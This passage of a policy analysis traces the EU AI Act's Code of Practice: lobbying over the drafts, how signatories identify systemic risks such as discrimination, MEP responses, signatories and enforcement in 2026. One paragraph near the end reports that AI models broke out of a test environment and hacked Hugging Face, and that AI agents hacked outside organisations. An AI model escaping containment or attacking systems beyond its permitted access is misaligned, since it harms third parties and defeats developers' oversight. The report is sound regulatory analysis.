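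At the Paris summit, a week after the criticism from Meta and Google, the Commission's Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft was nearly a month late, so the drafters finished it after that promise and Vance's speech.

### The evidence against, and what can be concluded

The drafters gave a legal reason for the change, and the AI Office's ban on financial interests makes corruption unlikely. But an independent expert can still be persuaded by a lobbyist's argument or worry that companies will refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that this worry gave companies leverage, because some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025.

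The open consultations are also evidence against the view that industry simply captured the drafting process. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, welcomed the chairs' openness in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), and Google had complained to the Commission in January that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. But companies can also lobby through consultations, and the drafters did not say which stakeholders had persuaded them to loosen the rules on risk tiers.

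Industry's continued dissatisfaction is better evidence that companies' influence was limited. The day after the third draft appeared, CCIA told Euronews (2025) that "serious issues" remained, and the draft still included outside assessors and the risks of manipulation and loss of control. In a statement on 10 July, CCIA Europe said that even the final Code imposed a "disproportionate burden". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign eight days later, repeating its charge of overreach. Lobbyists have reason to keep complaining whatever they win, so the complaints alone prove little, but the demands that the drafters rejected show that companies could not dictate the text.

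Company lobbying probably contributed to the demotion of discrimination. The companies asked for it, had better access than their opponents, and could threaten not to sign. It is unknown whether the lobbying was decisive, because the drafters could have reached the same result from their reading of the law, and their internal deliberations do not appear to be public. The evidence that the US government influenced the change is much weaker. The mission's letter responded to the third draft, so it cannot have caused it, and nothing made public links Vance's speech or the tariff threats to a particular change.

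In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also announced a complaint about the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. They addressed it to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the complaint concerned Wavestone, which had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera, which belongs to Accenture, a company that sells generative AI services. Insiders had told the two groups that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have skewed the draft, but the groups gave no example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such commercial ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be politically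 problematic.

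## What the final Code requires and how it has been applied

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. The nine drafters who had worked on systemic risk put their rules in a separate Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The chapter no longer lists risks "for potential consideration". Every signatory must now consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but still judges for itself whether any of them is systemic.

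### How a signatory identifies systemic risks

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory has to:

1. compile a list of risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic;
2. analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list;
3. decide from this analysis which of the risks are systemic;
4. add four specified risks, whatever the analysis shows.

Each signatory builds its list of risks from the five types in Article 3(65) of the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code adds examples that signatories "will draw upon", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories must also take account of serious incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and relevant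 information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office can therefore make a risk hard to overlook by publishing information about it.

The analysis depends on three "essential characteristics", which are the conditions in Article 3(65): a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market and the ability to spread at scale. Six "contributing characteristics" also inform the decision. Four resemble features listed in the third draft: speed, cascading effects, harm that is hard to reverse, and harm that a few actors or events can cause. The other two are risk that grows with a model's capabilities (or may emerge at the frontier) and risk that grows with the model's reach.

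The specified risks cover the same subjects as the third draft's selected risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

### What the drafters changed after March

The biggest change to the compulsory list is in the entry on manipulation. The third draft focused on distorting individuals' behaviour. The final entry covers the "strategic" distortion of "behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision makers, and mentions that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Helping someone run a covert campaign to sway an election now clearly falls within a risk that every signatory must assess. Other threats to democracy, such as a chatbot giving voters wrong information without anyone intending it, fit the entry less well because the distortion must be strategic.

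The drafters also dropped a restriction they had added. In March they had asked whether a further risk was specific to the high-impact capabilities of the signatory's own model. The final Code returns to the Act's wording, which refers to the capabilities of general-purpose models as a class.

Neither text settles what "specific to" means. The contributing characteristics include a risk's increasing with capabilities, which fits the looser reading, that a risk qualifies if advanced capabilities make it substantially worse. The drafters preferred a stricter reading. In a July 2025 statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they asked the Commission to declare that the extra duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The request suggests they did not think the text already made this clear. Their statement is not part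 of the Code, and under the Code, signatories are to resolve doubts about the risk lists in good faith and in light of the Act's definition.

The final Code makes risk tiers the default again, whereas the March draft had made them optional for everything outside the compulsory list. A signatory must set measurable tiers for every systemic risk it identifies, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may use other acceptance criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four the Code specifies.

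### The hiring example under the final Code

In the earlier example, a provider's model ranked job applicants from one ethnic group too low. Under the final Code, the provider can hardly leave discrimination out of its first list, because non-discrimination is one of the examples it must draw upon. ("Draw upon" is admittedly weaker than "include", so a provider looking for a way out might start there.)

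It must then analyse the risk. The Code names discriminatory bias and the number of business users as possible sources of systemic risk, and both are present here. The harm can also spread at scale, since every tool built on the model may inherit the flaw. The impact on the EU market is at least arguably significant.

The provider can still stop at the capability test, as under the third draft, by arguing that older models are biased too. On the looser reading, it would also have to ask whether its model's capabilities make the problem substantially worse, for example because employers trust a very capable model to reject thousands of people with little human review.

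A provider that drops a risk must still send the AI Office a Model Report before release, describing its process for identifying risks of all five types, including those to fundamental rights. It must also keep a record of its key decisions and provide it on request. The Code does not expressly require a written reason for each rejected risk, so a provider might describe its process in general terms until the AI Office asks for more.

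If a provider learns that its model led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and the breach counts as a serious incident, the provider must report it within 15 days. It must then take the incident into account when it next identifies risks.

If the provider decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must follow the full procedure. It must develop scenarios, run state-of-the-art evaluations, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier model or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The provider may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. According to CSET, the provider must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

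### What the public gets to see

Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their Safety and Security Framework and a detailed report on each model. Under Measure 10.2, they publish only summaries of these documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries, and do not have to publish one for a model that is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed.

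A published summary of a Model Report has to include the results of the risk assessment and the mitigations in broad terms, but it does not have to explain how the company identified its risks. In the hiring example, an outsider might find nothing about discrimination in the summary and be unable to tell whether the company had examined the risk and rejected it or had barely looked.

### The MEPs' two responses

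Just before the Code came out, Benifei, McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak sent written questions to the Commission. All but McNamara had signed the March letter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported on 9 July that the MEPs objected to the "last-minute removal" of key areas such as public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They also complained that providers had reportedly seen the text while nobody had consulted Parliament. The Commission published the Code the next day, so the questions came too late to change it. It is unclear what the Commission answered.

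The MEPs' complaint about transparency is hard to reconcile with the published drafts, because the third draft, published in March, already required publication only where necessary. They may have been referring to an unpublished version from between March and July. Their complaint about risk assessment is easier to understand as a comparison with what they thought the Act required, because the final text was stronger on rights and democracy than the March draft.

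A week after the questions, Benifei and McNamara spoke more favourably of the Code as co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act. MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025) quotes them calling it a "compromise that retains core protections". They acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure on the drafting. *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, from CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, reports that they also urged all providers to sign and implement the whole Code, and asked the Commission and member states to resist any weakening of it. According to the headline of Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, they feared for the Code's implementation.

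The change of tone does not mean the MEPs had withdrawn their objection. On 9 July a public challenge could still, in theory, affect the text. By 16 July the text was final, and several large companies had yet to say whether they would sign. Attacking it then would have given them another reason to refuse. After publication, the Italian news agency ANSA (2025) reported Benifei as saying that the text was "not perfect" because of pressure from large developers, but that it now "must be rigorously applied", with checks and sanctions. He was accepting a partial defeat while staying consistent with the earlier objection, and he moved the argument from the Code's wording to its enforcement.

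The industry group CCIA Europe was not satisfied either. On 10 July it acknowledged that the safety measures were clearer than before, but still found them too prescriptive, particularly on external evaluations. It thought the copyright rules had got worse, and it repeated its earlier complaints about overreach and the disadvantages of signing. It did not object in its statement to the return of fundamental rights to the process, perhaps because it saw little extra burden in a duty to consider risks that a provider can then rule out.

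In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) describe the Code's reception as mixed. Some technology companies welcomed the final changes, while civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied.

### The assessment of the Code and its signatories

The negotiators had asked Virkkunen in March to reject a Code that narrowed the law. But on 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the final version meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board, in which each member state has one representative, also found it adequate. Regulators therefore accept the Code as a way to show compliance, but their assessment does not bind a court, which could still read Article 3(65) differently.

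By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The Commission's April list had 28 names. Eight of those companies, none of them leading model developers, were no longer listed by September, and one new company had joined.

Meta, which had announced its refusal in July 2025, was still missing. So were DeepSeek and Alibaba.

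Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it made the same commitments on systemic risk as OpenAI and Google. It has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

The Code is voluntary, but signing it affects how a company is regulated. In its questions and answers on the Code, last updated in July 2026, the European Commission promises that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to it. If a signatory follows the Code's process in good faith and concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk, the AI Office would probably have to dispute that conclusion under the Code before it could accuse the company of breaching Article 55.

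### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For that first year, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their availability (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

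Staffing may limit the AI Office's enforcement more than its legal powers do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The drafters had recommended 100 people for the office's safety unit in their July 2025 statement. A small team has to choose its cases and is likely to start with the dangers that look most urgent.

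The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other companies' models. A software company in the hiring example could now complain if the provider withheld information the company was entitled to.

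The first big cases concern security. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Benifei called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively and complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

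It is disputed whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Code helps the AI Office somewhat, because both companies committed to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But these cases involve cyber offence and loss of control, two risks that every draft required providers to assess, so they don't show how the AI Office would treat a provider that had screened out discrimination as a systemic risk.

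No revision of the risk lists appears to be under way. The Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. The drafters had asked for a similar schedule, with emergency updates in rare cases.

### Whether signatories assess other risks to rights

The final Code's value for fundamental rights depends on whether companies ever identify a systemic risk beyond the four it specifies. There is little public evidence that they do, and this is hard to check because the full Model Reports are confidential. The new process gives companies a reason to look for risks beyond those covered in most of their earlier safety frameworks, but they can follow it and still identify only the same four.

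A model framework from METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI systems, suggests how some specialists understood the task. METR based it mainly on the final Safety and Security chapter and wrote it for an imaginary developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". A developer with that aim is unlikely to spend much effort on biased hiring. However, the framework is weak evidence of what signatories do, because METR offers it only as an example and warns that it may not fully follow the Code.

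The AI Office is much better placed to answer the question because it can read the Model Reports, compare how different companies screened the same risk, and ask for the reasoning behind an exclusion. If every signatory excluded discrimination as a risk with the same argument about older models, the Office would have to decide whether to accept the strict reading.

### Sexual deepfakes and the omnibus law

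Sexual deepfakes test the drafters' reliance on other laws. Non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material were on the third draft's optional list and are now among the examples that signatories must draw upon. But as with biased hiring, a provider could conclude on the strict reading of the capability test that the risk is not systemic, because much weaker image generators can also make such pictures.

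In 2026 the EU's legislators banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban is part of the "AI omnibus", which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify the Act. Gao says the ban applies from 2 December 2026.

The drafters can cite this ban as support for their view that some serious harms belong in other rules, since a ban on systems covers tools built on small models that the Code would never cover. But the legislators had to add it more than a year after the drafters had called such risks "better addressed" elsewhere, which suggests that the existing rules were not enough. Because the ban applies to systems, it also does not replace assessing the general-purpose models that companies build them on.

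The same law temporarily widened the gap for discrimination in hiring by postponing the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require the software companies in the example to check their tools for bias, and the model's provider may already have decided that the risk is not systemic.
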